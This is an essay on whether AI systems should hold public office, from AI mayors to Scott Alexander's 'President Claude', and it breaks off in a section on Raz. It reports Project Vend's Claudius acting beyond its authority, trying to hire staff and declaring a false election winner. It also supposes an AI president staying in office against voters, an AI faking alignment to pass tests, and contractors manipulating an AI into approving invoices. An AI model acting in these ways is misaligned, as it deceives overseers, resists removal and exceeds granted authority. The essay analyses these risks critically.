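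The AI did better on the target its designers had set, but it would probably have lost an election to the rule. This may be partly because the researchers explained the rule to players, but told players under the AI only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. An AI mayor would have the same disadvantage if nobody could follow its reasons.

For a city, the more useful lesson may be that the council could use an AI to search for a good way to set water charges, and then adopt a rule that residents can read. Koster and colleagues hoped that machine learning would help by "informing, rather than replacing, human policymakers".

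Later work has extended the method but has not brought it much closer to a real government. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviewed its use for auctions and taxes. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) moved the shared-pool game to large simulated networks and again reduced the AI's policy to readable rules.

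### Drafting a compromise

Mayors spend a lot of time looking for wording that people who disagree can accept. In 2024 Tessler and colleagues presented the "Habermas Machine", which uses two language models to find such wording. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes it, members of a group submit their opinions. One model drafts statements for the group, and the other predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The members criticise the best draft, and the system revises it. More than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators.

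The lead is real but modest, since 50% would have been a tie. The system also does less than a human chairing a meeting, because it doesn't tell participants anything about the issue, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes. If everyone in the room wrongly believes that the library roof is sound, the system will look for common ground without correcting them.

The system's goal is also open to dispute. Tessler's team trained it to find statements that people endorse, and people easily endorse vague ones. Everyone in a divided town might agree that "the city should protect services for children while spending responsibly", but the mayor would still have to decide whether to close the branches. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises a 2025 critique by Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself never thought discussion should aim at consensus.

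*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) uses "common ground" to mean what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, and a statement of common ground can include the points on which they still disagree. A council could use such a statement from an AI mediator to see what it needs to vote on, which would be useful even if the AI made no decisions.

The mediator can handle far more opinions than a human could, but people still have to read the drafts and reply. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would save residents time, but they would be endorsing a compromise reached without them, so the 56% result wouldn't apply.

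### Predicting what will happen

Almost every public decision relies on a forecast, such as how much tax a city will collect next year. AI has improved at forecasting faster than the people who run forecasting competitions expected. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, but that AI might overtake them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems level with "superforecasters", the most accurate human forecasters, on its own set of questions. On September 5 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

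The winning systems are usually language models with extra software for finding and weighing evidence. Their main advantage is how much they can read. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes one that interpreted Amharic-language election results from Ethiopia to answer a single question. Although its author works with Preseen, a company that enters these systems, the article compares the cups to exhibition matches and doesn't treat them as proof that AI equals the best humans.

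A mayor needs a different kind of forecast, about what will happen if the city does one thing rather than another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters were significantly worse at these conditional questions about a year ago. The researchers consulted for the article thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on them. They wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person, and a better test was still months away.

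Even an accurate conditional forecast can lead to a bad decision. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that teenage crime will rise in cities that close libraries. Cities tend to close libraries when they run out of money, and they cut youth clubs at the same time, so the loss of the clubs may be what raises crime. A mayor who kept the libraries open to prevent crime might be wasting the money.

### Winning people over

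Mayors also have to persuade people, for instance to accept a tax rise. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI and human persuasion, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

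The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though they included four world champions, helped choose the topics and had paid time to research them. It also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. When people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, the AI's effect on donations was more than three times as large as the fundraisers' effect.

The AI's advantage in persuasion came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims, and participants largely couldn't tell who had told them false things. A mayor with this skill could therefore use it to promote a bad budget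 as easily as a good one.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also volunteers in a paid study who chatted for about 14 minutes. Angry parents at a school meeting might leave, and a mayor speaking to them can't deliver 294 words a second.

### Shops, a café and a disputed election

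The experiments so far each tested one skill for a short time. Anthropic tried something closer to a whole job by letting a version of its AI model Claude, called Claudius, run a small shop in its office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told Claudius to "generate profits" by stocking popular products, so humans had again set the target.

The first attempt, in 2025, failed. Claudius sold goods at a loss, gave excessive discounts and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius", according to VendingMarketWatch's *Can AI run a successful vending business?*

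Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models, better tools and compulsory checks on prices and delivery times largely ended weekly losses in the second phase. Adding a second AI as chief executive helped less. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the two AIs had the same blind spots because they ran on the same model. The United Arab Emirates runs a similar risk by using one AI adviser throughout its government.

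Several of Claudius' mistakes would have been serious in a city hall. During a vote on what to call the chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for the name "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it. It then announced that a member of staff called Mihir had been elected the real chief executive, and humans had to take back control. It also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. Both AIs were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions in advance, a kind of contract that American law has banned since 1958.

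Few human shopkeepers would have known about the onion law either, and an employee caught the mistake in time. The election is more worrying, because checking who voted for what requires no expert knowledge.

Andon Labs, the company that set up Claudius' shop with Anthropic, has since given AI agents larger businesses. In San Francisco it gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop with two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock and design and hired the staff, but scheduled nobody to work on opening day, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). By September the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, if the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) is right.

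An AI agent called Mona, using Google's Gemini model, runs a café in Stockholm. It arranged the electricity, found staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Andon Labs thought Mona lost track of old orders once they no longer fitted into the text the model could consider at one time. In about a month, Mona spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and took $5,700 in sales. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that in November the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the AI's running costs matched or exceeded the café's takings.

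These cases are weaker evidence against AI than they look, because many new cafés lose money under human owners and nobody ran a similar café with the same budget and a human manager for comparison. They still suggest that an AI can be good at setting up an organisation and fail at the routine work of running it, and running a city is mostly routine work.

### Simulated cities

A simulation would be a cheaper way to test an AI mayor, but its results depend on what the researchers put into it. In *SimCity* (2025), language models play citizens who are instructed to seek more money, a stable job and a wider variety of products. A mayor who did well in such a city would have satisfied wishes the researchers chose, and no simulated citizen would object to closing a library that real residents loved.

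*GPS-Bench* (2026) tests language models on real policies. It uses public records to reconstruct what was known before a decision, then has the models predict what came next. According to the paper, researchers rarely check policy simulations against what actually happened, so this is a useful advance. But a model that perfectly predicted a council's decisions, including the bad ones, would not necessarily make better decisions than the council.

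### Why good scores may not add up to a good mayor

Even if one AI system came top in all these tests, it would be unclear whether it should run a city, mainly because somebody had already chosen the tests' targets. Claudius had to make a profit and the forecasters had to be right, but a city has no such preset target. If an AI mayor repairs the roads and closes two library branches, while a human mayor in the next town does the opposite, nobody can say who governed better without deciding how much libraries matter compared with smooth roads. Residents disagree about this, and whoever sets the weights for an official score has already made much of the mayor's decision.

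Some results also take longer to appear than a trial lasts. A mayor who stops replacing old water pipes will have a better budget for years, and this would look like a success in a four-year trial. In the meantime a factory may open or a recession may begin, and the mayor will get credit or blame for it.

People also adapt to whoever is in charge. Forecasters in the Metaculus Cup predict events that aren't arranged to fool them, but Claudius had customers who were trying to trick it. Anthropic says the shop's results improved partly because staff grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts. Contractors who want a share of a city's budget would keep trying. If one of them found wording that made the AI approve inflated invoices, the same wording would probably work again the next month, and in every other city that used the same model.

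Crises are rare, so a trial of an AI mayor may not include one. If a city has a serious flood once every 30 years on average, only about one in eight four-year terms will include one. The AI could serve three successful terms without anyone learning what it does when bridges are closed, the power is out and half the reports it receives are wrong.

### Nobody measures human politicians either

Supporters of AI officeholders can reply that human mayors have never passed such a test. Voters don't know a candidate's forecasting record, and many vote by party. A mayor can win re-election because the national economy improved. If nobody can measure performance in office, it seems unfair to demand measurements only from the AI.

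An AI should be judged against the human who would otherwise do the job, who may also decide without reading the relevant reports, rather than against a standard of flawlessness. But the second premise of the performance argument is that the AI would decide better than that human, and nobody can know whether this is true without a way to measure how well each of them decides.

We also know much more about humans in office than about AI. Thousands of people have been mayors, and cities have auditors, councils and conflict-of-interest rules to deal with their familiar failures. AI may fail in ways those safeguards would miss. For example, an auditor who checks for theft might not check whether an AI mayor can be talked into recognising the wrong winner of an election.

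The human opponents in these experiments were debaters, fundraisers, forecasters, mediators and people who had played a coin game, not politicians. Beating a debating champion is impressive, but a serving mayor might have done better or worse than any of these opponents.

### What a fair trial would compare

An inexpensive first step in a fair trial would be to have an AI write down, for a year, what it would do about every item on a city's agenda. It would have the same papers as the mayor, and its answers would be sealed before the mayor decided. Independent reviewers could later compare the two sets of decisions, rewritten in one style so that they couldn't tell which were the AI's. Using new decisions would avoid the risk that the model had learned the outcomes during training, as it may have with old ones. But the trial would show the consequences only of the mayor's decisions, and it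 wouldn't test how well the AI resists manipulation, because people would have little reason to manipulate an AI without power.

The next stage would need real power and many cities. Suppose 30 cities of similar size agreed to take part, and each council published its priorities and their weights before anyone knew who would govern. A lottery could then give ten of them a mayor who works without AI, ten a mayor with AI advice, and ten a proxy who signs whatever the AI decides unless it would be illegal or dangerous. Without the middle group, a win for the AI might show only that its analysis was useful, which a human mayor could have had too. (Whether humans make good use of such advice is a question of its own.)

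All the mayors would need the same powers, staff and information. The researchers would count each time a proxy refused to sign as a decision that the AI couldn't safely make alone. They could hire people to try to cheat all 30 cities, and stage surprise flood exercises so that the comparison included a simulated crisis. They would also have to inspect the water pipes several years after the trial ended.

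Even then, ten cities per group would reveal only large differences. By the time the engineers had inspected the pipes, the AI that had governed those cities would be long out of date. Voters would have to decide whether the results still applied to its successor, which might be better at budgets and easier or harder to fool. When a human mayor runs for re-election, voters at least know they are judging the same person who served the last term.

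## The argument for electing a better AI president

A fair trial of AI mayors would take years and might still leave voters unsure. In "Against Against Handover", an October 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the American essayist Scott Alexander instead asks readers to suppose that an AI candidate for president is better than every human rival. He then asks why anybody would vote against it.

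### Handover and succession

Alexander thinks critics are confusing two views. Successionists think AIs should take over from humans, even if that means killing people or ignoring their interests, a view he calls very bad. Handoverists think humans should put their own interests first, but that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests well, a view he finds plausible.

The distinction is fair, because someone who wants an AI government for people's sake would have to oppose it if it made people worse off, while a successionist would not. But this difference in aims won't reassure a critic who expects a handover to go wrong whatever its supporters intended.

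Alexander treats the state as a service provider that supplies coordination, public order and redistribution so that individuals can pursue their own goals. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than humans, cities would eventually use them, and he thinks the same reasoning should apply to legislators and presidents. He suspects that people who recoil from this hold a nationalist view, in which the state expresses the life of a people and one of its members should lead it.

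Other reasons to hesitate are less nationalist. Much of politics is disagreement about what the government should do, whereas people mostly agree on what rubbish collectors should do. Redistribution takes money from some people and gives it to others, so it is hardly a service to everyone. People also can't opt out of the state as they could a subscription service.

### Soldiers that believe in democracy

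Alexander makes five proposals, from the weakest to the strongest. He calls the weakest "Kemalist AI", and it concerns the army rather than an elected office. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. Would-be tyrants today need workers to run the economy and soldiers to enforce their orders. Workers and soldiers believe in democracy, and would rise up against a tyrant.
2. Powerful AI could replace both, so a tyrant would no longer need their cooperation.
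3. Whoever commanded an army of AIs could then seize power. A president with sole command could do it alone. If the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff also had to approve each order, they and the president could do it together.
4. A majority of voters could approve every military order with personal digital keys, but no country is likely to set this up.
5. So the AI soldiers themselves should be aligned to democracy, rather than to any person or group.

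Alexander admits that this would already be a handover, because the government would ultimately depend on what AIs value. But he argues that governments already depend on what soldiers value, and that the new arrangement would just be more final.

This is probably Alexander's best argument, because it doesn't assume that AI is any good at governing. It only requires a choice between AIs that obey a few powerful people and AIs that can refuse them. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, found no stable alternative better than a handover, except not building superintelligent AI. That exception matters because Alexander assumes such AI will exist.

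The name "Kemalist" presumably refers to Turkey, where officers who saw themselves as guardians of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk's secular republic overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. AI soldiers loyal to democracy would also have to decide when a president had stopped being democratic. Suppose a president ignores a court order to recount one state's votes and claims that the court has exceeded its powers. If the soldiers disobey too readily, they are staging a coup themselves, but if they wait until they are certain, it may be too late to stop the president. Human soldiers face the same difficulty, but they disagree with each other, and a coup needs many of them to agree. Copies of one model would probably all reach the same conclusion at once.

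### A president, a parliament and a god

Alexander then supposes that the AI soldiers are honest and the politicians are not. Psychopaths use AI-made propaganda to scare people into voting for them and share out the future's wealth among their friends. He thinks it would be tempting to let the honest AIs govern directly. The smallest change that would allow this is a constitutional amendment letting an AI run for president, which leads to the proposal he calls "President Claude", after Anthropic's AI model. (The Constitution currently requires a natural-born citizen aged at least 35, and three quarters of the states would have to ratify a change.)

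His next proposal, the "Parliament of Angels", gives every citizen a personal AI representative. Citizens train their AIs by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire, or naming a favorite commentator and listing where they disagree. Each AI negotiates with all the others and votes as its citizen would if the citizen were smarter and better informed, and had thousands of hours to spare. Citizens can override their AIs and vote directly on any issue.

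The aim is to avoid both corrupt representatives and careless voters. Alexander says that interest groups in California, where voters decide many laws themselves, keep trying to sneak things past the voters. His example is an "End Homelessness Act" that gives one cent to ending homelessness and, far down the page, $10 billion to the group that proposed it. An AI that read the whole act would notice the $10 billion.

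Alexander tried something more modest in Astral Codex Ten's *Use AI This Election*. He described his politics and favorite writers to Claude and asked it about each race in California's June 2026 primary. He stressed that he wasn't claiming AI could decide better than the voter. Evidence from the Netherlands supports his caution. In *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, Erikson (2026) reports that before the 2025 parliamentary election popular chatbots vastly over-recommended two of the 15 parties and ignored the middle ground. A parliament of such AIs would therefore have been more polarised than the country.

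Better models might fix that, but people would still have trouble knowing whether an AI represents them faithfully. If a woman's AI votes for a tax she dislikes, it may have misunderstood her, or it may have worked out what she would think if she knew more. She can't tell which without doing the reading the AI was supposed to save her.

The override also makes bargaining harder. Suppose rural voters' AIs agree to support a city railway in return for repairs to country roads. If the voters can reject the railway once the road repairs are approved, city voters' AIs have little reason to trust the deal.

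*Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (Parekh, 2026) lists the two remaining proposals as "Night Watchman" and "God". Political philosophers use "night watchman" for a state that does little more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud. Under the "God" proposal, if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, they would ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) thinks Alexander favors the "God" version, in which an AI is asked to arrange the world, and asks how most of humanity would consent to it. President Claude at least has to win an election, but asking an AI to arrange the world does not guarantee another election.

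### What President Claude would have to be like

Alexander sets his imaginary election in 2028. The human candidates are JD Vance, Marco Rubio, Gavin Newsom and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and the fifth candidate is "Claude 10". The argument for voting for it can be put like this:

1. Government exists to serve people, and a president is a public servant. (Moral)
2. Voters should therefore choose a president for qualities such as competence, honesty and good judgment. (Moral)
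3. Claude 10 has more of these qualities than any of the human candidates. (Stipulated)
4. Nothing about being human matters enough to outweigh them. (Moral)
5. Therefore people should vote for Claude 10.

The performance argument concludes that the best performer should have the job. Alexander's conclusion is more modest, because Claude 10 takes office only if voters choose it, so he needn't claim that skill creates a right to rule. (Theories of authority disagree about how much an election can add.)

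To support the fourth premise, he points out that white people who voted for Barack Obama in 2008 can't have cared much about having a president who looked like them. This is true, but a human president of any race breathes the country's air, may have children in its army and will live under its laws after leaving office. These facts give even a selfish president some reason to govern well. Alexander could answer that an AI with no selfishness doesn't need selfish reasons. The fourth premise therefore relies heavily on what he stipulates about Claude 10, which is a great deal:

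| What Alexander stipulates about Claude 10 | What voters could check before the election |
|---|---|
| It is perfectly aligned. It has no wants of its own and desires only to serve the American people and the world | Very little, because a system with other aims might behave the same way in order to win |
| It is smarter than the other candidates, and better in every measurable way | Test results, although no test covers the whole job |
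| It is incapable of lying | Whether testers have caught it lying, which wouldn't prove that it can't |
| It has few deficits, and where it has them it consults wiser people and doesn't act too soon | Its behavior in simulated crises, if it can't tell them from real ones |
| It is courageous, charismatic and unfailingly kind | Charm and kindness in conversation. Courage is hard to judge in something that may have nothing to fear |
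| It has thoughtful views on when to follow its own conscience and when to defer to the public | Its answers about past decisions |
| Its policy opinions are closer to yours than any other candidate's | Its stated opinions, although language models tend to agree with whoever is asking |

The scenario also assumes that the country already has AI soldiers loyal to democracy.

The stipulation about policy can be true for any one reader, but not for every voter. Suppose the candidates' policies differ only on the top rate of income tax. The four humans propose 30%, 35%, 45% and 50%, and Claude 10 proposes 40%. A voter who wants 39% is closest to Claude 10, but a voter who wants 30% agrees exactly with one of the humans. Claude 10's honesty and skill might win over some voters who prefer a human candidate's tax rate, as a good human candidate's might. Others would reasonably vote against it and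 have to live under its government if it won.

### Whether anyone could check the candidate

Alexander expects readers to object that the AI will turn out to be evil or fatally flawed, and he regards this as refusing the thought experiment. Borrowing a line from Kant, he writes that nobody has ever made anything straight from the crooked timber of humanity, but that a furniture machine can cut almost perfect right angles.

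Nobody has a reliable instrument for checking motives, and Teslo doubts that people could ever determine whether an AI was benevolent. An AI that wanted to serve the public would behave well in tests, but so would one that had merely learned what testers reward. So might an AI that wanted something else and had worked out that it must win the election first. The differences between them might not show until the AI was president.

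Defenders can reply that nobody can read a human candidate's mind either, and that voters often elect liars. In some ways an AI is easier to examine. Testers could put ten thousand copies of Claude 10 through simulated presidencies and offer each one bribes.

Voters might also be able to look inside an AI candidate. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz describes a new claim that most individual neurons in a neural network have one understandable meaning each, so researchers could label them one by one. He thought people initially overreacted to the claim, but he still lowered his estimate of how hard these systems would be to understand. Even a complete set of labels might not reveal how the neurons combine into a motive, but it would give voters more information than they have about Vance or Newsom.

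This reply shows that checking an AI isn't hopeless, but a mistake would have different consequences. If voters misjudge a human, they get a liar of roughly ordinary ability, whose staff talk to journalists and who must leave after two terms. A dishonest AI that was smarter than everyone investigating it would be harder to catch and remove. The AI soldiers are supposed to protect the country from a bad president, but if the same testers had approved both by the same methods, the testers may have missed the same faults in both.

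This objection no longer applies if we grant the stipulations. Someone who says "I'd vote for it if I knew all that were true, but I never could" agrees with Alexander about the principle. But a country can't write the stipulations into its constitution. The amendment would presumably open the ballot to AIs in general, and Claude 10 might run against models from four other companies, all of which give excellent answers when asked about their devotion to the public.

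### Dismissing a president that means well

In Alexander's scenario elections continue, so voters who were tired of President Claude in 2032 could choose Newsom instead, just as a city can end its contract with a firm that supplies robot rubbish collectors. If voters couldn't dismiss Claude, it would be odd to call it a servant. The amendment would need to deal with term limits, since the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Somebody would have to decide whether Claude 11 was a new candidate.

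The AI soldiers are harder to dismiss. If a group of officials could retrain them, it could make them obey its own orders, which is the danger they were meant to remove. They protect democracy only while nobody can easily change them, not even a public with good reason to.

The right to dismiss a president also works only if the president agrees to leave. Claude 10 has no personal ambition, but it aims to serve the American people. If it were confident that its opponent would serve them badly, it would have a reason to stay in office, or at least to campaign very hard. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI is already more persuasive in writing than champion debaters, and even a candidate that can't lie could sway voters by choosing which truths to mention.

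Alexander could reply that a perfectly aligned AI would understand that serving people includes leaving when they ask. That is reasonable, but it should be a separate stipulation, because kindness and intelligence don't guarantee it. When Koenfucius asked today's Claude about Alexander's idea, its answer included the sensible rule that a ruler should keep intact the means of handing power back. What a chatbot writes about power isn't evidence of how a later model would use it. To follow the rule, the country would have to keep enough human officials who could run the treasury and the army without AI, and pay them to maintain their skills even though the AI did the work better.

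Voters could remove President Claude if we also stipulate that it is willing to leave and that soldiers would enforce an election result. But they would still depend on the goodwill of AIs. Alexander thinks citizens already depend on the goodwill of soldiers in much the same way, although thousands of human soldiers are unlikely to all change their minds on the same day.

### The company behind the candidate

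Anthropic would choose Claude 10's values and might be able to retrain it after the election, so a vote for Claude 10 would also give Anthropic some power, as with an AI mayor.

Other people would try to influence the company. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mowshowitz quotes in a discussion of AI juries, observed that when AIs control something important, powerful parties may press their makers to slant them. Politicians already take an interest in chatbots that only advise voters. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which companies that steer chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be committing consumer fraud. The New Republic's *Trusting Chatbots With Our Ballots (at the Worst Possible Moment)* objected that the Trump administration would decide what counts as ideological. If an AI ran against a sitting president, the president's appointees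 could use such a policy to influence how the company trained it.

The objection applies to whichever company trains the winning AI. Anthropic may not want the power, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called handing government to AI a terrible idea, but another company might want it.

One possible answer is to let the public choose the candidate's values. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected citizens, who would serve two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how a model should behave, from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public with 100,000 signatures. The federal government would buy only models trained on one of the three. Frazier designed this for government contracts, but a country could apply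 the same rule to AI candidates.

This would help, though the company would still do the training. A constitution describes how a model should behave, but the model can depart from it by accident or because someone at the company wanted it to. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, would help prepare the council's briefing and check the submissions, so a president who controlled the agency would have another way to influence a rival.

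A country could also freeze the model on election day and publish a digital fingerprint of it, so that anyone with access to a copy could check that nobody had altered it. This would prevent anyone from secretly slanting the president, but it would also prevent corrections to the model.

Suppose again that Claude 10 is everything Alexander says, and wouldn't favor Anthropic over the public. It is meant to serve both the American people and the world, so somebody still had to decide how much each should count. If a trade agreement would eliminate 10,000 American jobs and lift a million people abroad out of poverty, honesty and intelligence can't settle whether to sign it. Claude 10 could state its position and let voters judge, as a human candidate would. Anthropic's power would then resemble a political party's power to choose its nominee. That is tolerable if several companies and public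 bodies can put forward good candidates, but alarming if only one company can build a model fit for the job.

### The same model in every office

Alexander's complaint about corrupt politicians was mainly about the people who write the laws, which a president doesn't do. An honest president with a corrupt Congress could veto its bills and criticize them publicly, but couldn't pass better ones alone. So if the argument for electing Claude president works, it also supports making Claude a senator and probably a justice. Voters who wanted the best model available would tend to choose the same one each time, so Claude might propose a law, vote for it, sign it and rule on legal challenges to it.

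American government relies on rivalry between offices. A senator from the other party investigates the president partly because the senator gains by finding something wrong. If copies of one model held these offices, they would not have that incentive, and they would tend to miss the same mistakes, as the two AIs that ran Anthropic's shop apparently did.

Zhou (2026) goes further in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, which is partly a reply to Alexander. He argues that every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills, so no complex mind can be perfectly aligned even with itself. In his view, conflict between wills is often productive, and a permanent peace would create permanent losers, who would be right to resist. He also thinks nobody could trust any single force with authority over everyone.

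If Zhou is right, perfect alignment is impossible as well as hard to verify. This matters less for a presidential election than it seems, because nobody expects a human president to satisfy everyone. Alexander could replace "perfectly aligned" with "more decent and capable than the other four" and ask the same question. Zhou's argument is much stronger against "God", or against one model that holds every office, because people who lose out when a godlike AI arranges the world may never get another chance, while the losers of a presidential election can try again in four years.

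A country could give each branch of government a model from a different company. Parekh would spread power more widely, with billions of AIs working for eight billion people instead of one or two AIs in charge. Using models from different companies would reduce the power of any one developer, but it would do less to prevent shared mistakes, because companies train their models on much of the same text. Voters could also give Claude the presidency and keep humans in Congress and the courts. This would preserve the rivalry between branches, but it would also leave lawmaking to the politicians Alexander wanted to replace.

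Even a perfectly honest and selfless AI president might need a rival institution to correct its mistakes, though not to stop it from stealing, since Alexander allows Claude 10 a few deficits. He makes it humble enough to consult people wiser than itself, but a president who hears an objection and sincerely disagrees can carry on unless a court or another institution has the power to overrule it.

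### Altman's robot president and Lepore's answer

An opinion piece on the Greek site Eleftheria Online attributes a simpler version of the idea to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In this version, a robot president wouldn't take bribes from businesspeople or have personal ambitions, and it could constantly measure public opinion and decide according to citizens' wishes and interests.

The claim about bribes is the same one Edi Rama made for Diella in Albania, and it has the same weakness, because the people who run the system can still take bribes. The constant polling is more original. Altman's robot would try to find out what people want and then do it, whereas Alexander's candidate has political opinions and sometimes follows its conscience. The polling partly addresses the worry that a company would choose the president's values.

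But citizens' wishes often conflict with each other and with citizens' own interests. If 70% of people want a lower fuel tax and 70% want the road repairs that the tax pays for, the robot has to decide which wish to refuse. Somebody also has to write the poll questions, and surveys about AI have shown that wording alone can change the answers a lot. A president who followed the polls every day might never finish anything that is unpopular at first. A four-year term gives voters a chance to judge a new railway after it opens rather than while construction is disrupting the streets.

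Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard and a writer for The New Yorker, called an AI president a horrible idea, according to the same Greek piece. She said people don't want machines to rule them, and that machines shouldn't. Polls suggest she is right about what most Americans want now. But a country that had just elected an AI would evidently have wanted one, so her case depends on why machines shouldn't rule.

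Lepore gives a fuller answer in her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, published in August 2026. In the Scientific American interview *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she described the "Artificial State" as a replacement for constitutional democracy in which machines govern people who haven't consented. The machines belong to corporations whose owners nobody elected. She doesn't object to computers that help a government work, and mentions the tabulating machines that have counted the American census since the late nineteenth century.

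By that standard, an elected President Claude would be better than the Artificial State, because a majority of voters could have consented to it, at least on election day. But a private company would still own the president, and no election would change that. The government could buy the model or build its own, as Kazakhstan did for its state fund's AI director. The public would then own the model, but in practice the current administration would control it, including during a re-election campaign.

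## Whether better decisions give a right to rule

Without an election, the case for President Claude would rest on skill alone. Even if an AI would decide better than every available human, and would keep doing so in office, the performance argument still depends on its moral premise that being the best at a public job gives someone a claim to it.

A right to rule would include a right to enforce decisions and the power to give people a duty to obey them. Suppose a city forbids a homeowner called Ruth to turn her basement into a flat. If the city has the right to rule, it may enforce the ban, for instance by fining her, and she has a duty to obey it even if she thinks it is a mistake. Philosophers often call the power to create such duties "authority". A burglar who orders Ruth out of her basement at gunpoint gives her a strong reason to leave, but she has no duty to obey him.

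### Judging rulers by their results

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes evaluating democracy by its outcomes, compared with those of other methods, from evaluating it by whether the method itself is fair to people who disagree. The philosopher Richard Arneson uses only outcomes. His *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019) defines instrumentalism as the view that a society should have whichever political system would bring about the best consequences, as judged by impartial moral principles.

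In *Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy* (2003), Arneson argues that where democracy is legitimate, it is because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. But if an AI mayor would produce even better consequences, this would no longer be a reason to prefer an elected human.

Arneson argues that nobody has a basic right to a vote. He imagines five strangers roped together on a steep mountain. Three are experienced climbers, and the other two know nothing about mountains but demand an equal say in choosing the route. The three refuse and get their way because they are stronger. Arneson sides with them, because he thinks nobody has a right to take part in a decision if doing so makes it worse and causes others serious, avoidable harm.

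He then tries to remove features of the story that might be swaying us. He lowers the stakes from death to broken bones or a night in the cold, and he replaces the brief emergency with a mountain so tall that the climbers spend their lives descending it. He still thinks the experienced climbers should decide. If we replace them with an AI guide that knows the mountain better than anyone, the example becomes an argument for an AI mayor.

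The story is persuasive partly because everyone on the rope wants to get down safely, whereas city residents often want different things. Suppose two of the climbers would accept some extra danger to visit a chapel on the ridge. The guide can't judge how much the visit is worth from knowing about snow. Arneson could reply that impartial moral principles determine this too, and that the AI might be best at applying them. But we would then have to grant that the AI has better moral judgment than everyone else, as well as better forecasts and budgets. That is a much larger concession, and residents would have no agreed way to check whether the AI's moral judgment is better.

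### Brennan's incompetent juries

Jason Brennan's defence of epistocracy starts with the harm that incompetent people do when they have power. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan, 2011) describes three juries. One ignores the evidence, another relies on conspiracy theories, and a third convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan thinks it would be unjust to enforce any of these verdicts, even if the defendant happened to be guilty.

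From this Brennan derives a "competence principle", under which it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, if the people deciding are incompetent or morally unreasonable. The same applies if generally competent people make that particular decision badly. Brennan applies the principle to police officers, judges, ministers and politicians, and then to voters, whom he would require to demonstrate some competence.

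A mayor who closes libraries without reading the report on them may violate Brennan's principle. The principle disqualifies people from power but doesn't choose who should have it, so it doesn't entitle an AI to office for reading every report. Brennan made this distinction in a comment that Econlib (2011) published. An "authority tenet" treats expertise as a reason to give someone power, whereas an "anti-authority tenet" treats incompetence as a reason not to make others accept someone's power. His argument needs only the anti-authority tenet. A competent human mayor doesn't have to resign because an AI would do better, just as a competent surgeon doesn't have to stop operating because a better one works across town.

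The principle could also count against the AI. Brennan argues that a jury can't excuse one careless conviction by pointing to all the cases it decided well. So if an AI mayor with an excellent record revokes a café's license because of a forged email, the café's owner still has a valid complaint, despite that record. The same applies to human mayors.

Brennan argues that epistocracy would be less unjust than universal suffrage, even if it is not fully just. He accepts that it seems to fail a "qualified acceptability requirement", under which political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept.

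### Raz's test and a zoning decision

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz described how knowing better could create authority. Under his "service conception", authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do. Somebody has authority over a person who would act better on her own reasons by obeying than by relying on her own judgment.

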